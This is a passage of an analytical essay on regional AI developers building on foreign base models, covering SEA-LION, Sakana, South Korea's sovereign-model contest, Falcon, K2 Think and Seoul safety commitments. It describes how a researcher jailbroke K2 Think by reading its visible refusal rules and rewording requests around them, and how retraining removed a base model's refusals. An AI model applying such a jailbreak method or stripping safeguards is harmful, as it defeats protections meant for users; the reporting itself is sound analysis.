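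Singapore's state-backed developer, AI Singapore, is equally relaxed about building on a foreign model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists the country's flagship SEA-LION model beside Rakuten's and Abeja's as evidence of Chinese influence. But AI Singapore puts the base in the model's name, as in Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. SEA-LION exists to handle Southeast Asian languages that foreign companies neglect, and building it on a foreign model doesn't undermine that purpose.

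Sakana AI, another Japanese start-up, retrains foreign models to correct what it sees as faults. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that its chatbot uses three adapted models, from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. The DeepSeek base model refused 72% of politically sensitive questions, and Sakana's extra training cut that rate to nearly zero without lowering the model's scores on standard benchmarks. This benefits Japanese users, but it also means that a new developer can remove the safeguards it inherits from a base model.

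According to Stenlund (2026), in *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*, Sakana planned to start developing its own foundation model, Sawara, in November 2026, partly to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign technology in defence and cybersecurity.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry went further and made independent development a condition of support. It required the five teams in its contest to build a national foundation model to develop their models "from scratch", so a company accused of copying can lose its place in the programme.

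Upstage, a start-up, presented its Solar Open 100B on December 30, 2025. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the AI company Sionic, claimed that the model derived from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* says that he found a 96.8% similarity in parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling factors that keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range.

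The figure sounds damning, but scaling factors of this kind tend to be positive and to cluster around a common value. If Ko measured cosine similarity, the usual way to compare the direction of two lists of numbers, two unrelated lists could easily score as high. Suppose the factors in each list vary independently around their average, and let v be their standard deviation divided by that average. The expected similarity is then roughly

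1 ÷ (1 + v²)

With v = 0.18, this gives 1 ÷ 1.0324, or about 96.9%. A spread of less than a fifth around the average is therefore enough to produce Ko's result without copying. To show copying, he would have needed to subtract the averages first, or show that other unrelated models scored much lower.

On January 2, Upstage held a public session in Seoul and disclosed the model's full training record, which Huawei had not done when HonestAGI made accusations about Pangu. Ko's report later disappeared. In a follow-up quoted by Asia Business Daily, Ko accepted that similar designs would naturally produce similar numbers, but maintained that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code and should have said so from the start. Upstage said only that it had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase so that people could run the model more easily. DigitalToday reports that Upstage corrected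 the wording of its licence notice.

The original accusation had failed, and the lesser complaint about credit led to a small correction. The ministry had still ordered another round of verification, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage passed, and the science minister praised the outcome as a good sign for Korean AI.

Critics noticed that the vision encoder in the entry from Naver, the country's largest search company, resembled one from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can use. By January 16 the ministry had advanced the teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage to the next round. Yoo (2026), in *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*, writes that the ministry excluded Naver at the last minute for failing the independence requirements. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* notes that many in the industry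 had expected Naver to be selected. A team led by NC AI was also eliminated.

Peers raised both complaints and the press spread them, but only the ministry could impose the penalty. Crediting Alibaba on the first page of its documentation would have satisfied the credit norm, but it would not have spared Naver the penalty, because the encoder would still have been foreign.

The companies seem to have learned what the judges value. In April 2026, LG described the language and vision parts of its EXAONE 4.5 as built from scratch. In June, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) announced the company's own vision encoder. Naver pitched the encoder as defence technology, and military buyers might want domestic components anyway, so losing the contest may not have been its only reason. Still, Naver had replaced the type of component that lost it its place in the contest, which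 costs much more than responding with a NOTICE file, as Rakuten did.

Upstage also has to consider foreign governments. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told reporters in June that countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were approaching the company because South Korea looked neutral between America and China, according to DigitalToday. Secretly deriving its model from Z.ai's would have destroyed that selling point. A good technical reputation helps less in the contest itself, which by September had eliminated the model that *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) calls the best open-source model from outside China.

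### Falcon and K2 Think

In Abu Dhabi, the state owns or funds the main developers and has enough money to train models without a foreign base model. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained Falcon from scratch, so it had no base model to hide. Its best-known dispute with outside developers was over the licence for Falcon-40B. When TII released the model in May 2023, it asked for a 10% royalty from businesses that earned more than $1 million a year from it. Developers objected that this was hardly open, and within days TII switched to the Apache 2.0 licence.

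A government institute that wants prestige loses little by waiving royalties, and it gains users, so the possible income TII gave up is not strong evidence that it was responding to foreign disapproval. On safety, Falcon-40B's model card advised users to put guardrails and "appropriate precautions" in place before using the model in a product, which is close to what Rakuten wrote three years later.

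K2 Think, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, came out in September 2025. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built it with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The technical report names Qwen and includes a section on safety. The model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four groups of tests, which covered harmful requests, long conversations, cybersecurity and data protection, and jailbreaks. Its lowest score, 0.56, was for cybersecurity and data protection. Like DeepSeek's tests of R1, these mainly measured how the model responds to bad requests. The developers still disclosed more than Rakuten, which had published no scores of any kind.

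Within hours of K2 Think's launch, Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI jailbroke it. The model showed users its reasoning, including the rules it was applying when it refused a request, so he could reword the request to avoid each rule until the model complied. Researchers at ETH Zurich then disputed the performance claims, arguing that some test problems had appeared in the training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair.

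In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2, built on a 70-billion-parameter base it had trained itself, and advertised it as fully sovereign. Qwen had not been the main objection of either Polyakov or the Zurich researchers. The university may also have fixed the problems they raised, but it chose to advertise the model's independence, as LG and Naver did with theirs in South Korea.

### Which Seoul signatories kept their promise?

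Naver, Samsung, G42 and TII all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish the kind of framework that Z.ai still lacked at the end of 2025. METR's December 2025 count of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies includes Naver and G42 but not Samsung or TII.

Naver published its framework within weeks of the summit. The company promised to assess its most capable models for risks of misuse and loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. G42 followed in February 2025 with a framework that set thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities. Both documents look much like the American ones, and neither company had an obvious domestic rule to satisfy.

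However, Microsoft and the American government had real power over G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the group in 2024, and G42 needs American permission to buy the most advanced chips. Publishing a framework helps G42 persuade officials in Washington that it would handle those chips responsibly. TII answers mainly to its own government and has had less to gain from publishing one. Samsung builds AI largely for its own products, so few outsiders expect a safety policy from it.

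Naver's case shows that good conduct in one area may do little to help a developer in another. The company had kept its international safety promise more promptly than most signatories, but this did not help it when Korean officials asked where its encoder came from.

| Model | Audience that mattered most | State support | What critics objected to | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japanese customers and officials | Part of the training cost | Missing credit, Chinese base | Added a licence notice |
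| Abeja's Qwen2.5-32B | Business customers, Japanese researchers | Yes | No major dispute | Named the base from the start |
| SEA-LION | Singapore's government, regional users | Yes | Chinese base | Names the base |
| Solar Open 100B | The science ministry, foreign governments | Yes, through the contest | Alleged copying, then code credit | Opened its training record and corrected a notice |
| Naver's contest entry | The science ministry | Yes, through the contest | Foreign component | Later built its own |
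| Falcon-40B | Developers abroad, Abu Dhabi's government | State institute | Licence terms | Dropped the royalty |
| K2 Think | Researchers abroad, Abu Dhabi's government | State-funded university | Jailbreak, benchmark claims | Later advertised its own base |

Safety was at issue in only one of the seven cases, in which the critic had a working jailbreak as evidence. Governments paid in all seven cases but wanted different things. Singapore and Japan accepted a Chinese base model if the result was useful, while South Korea would not.

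### Models that nobody checks

Rakuten drew attention by claiming a national record and using public money. Most regional models get much less attention. One Japanese developer learned from a news story that several large Japanese companies had released their own models, and then wrote a post titled *Japanese LLMs are Publicly Available. Why Does Nobody Know About Them?*

Interest faded quickly even in Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten had called Japan's largest model. In late July its Hugging Face page showed 81 downloads over the previous month, which is very few even for a model too big for most people to run.

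The fewer people who download a model, the less likely it is that anyone will find a fault. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1% chance of opening its configuration file and comparing it with the licence. The chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is nearly 100% for 1,000 downloads, about 56% for 81, and less than 10% for 10. These numbers are invented, but a group with ten users can probably leave out a credit or a safety test without anyone pointing it out.

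Some little-known groups give credit anyway. KETI, a Korean research institute, published a model adapted from Naver's contest entry, named that entry as the base and added the line "Powered by HyperCLOVA X". If KETI kept the disputed vision encoder, its users also have a component that may have come from Alibaba through Naver. Software could automatically check the configuration file and licence notices of every upload, even for models that few people download, but those checks wouldn't show whether a small team had tested its model for dangers before uploading it.
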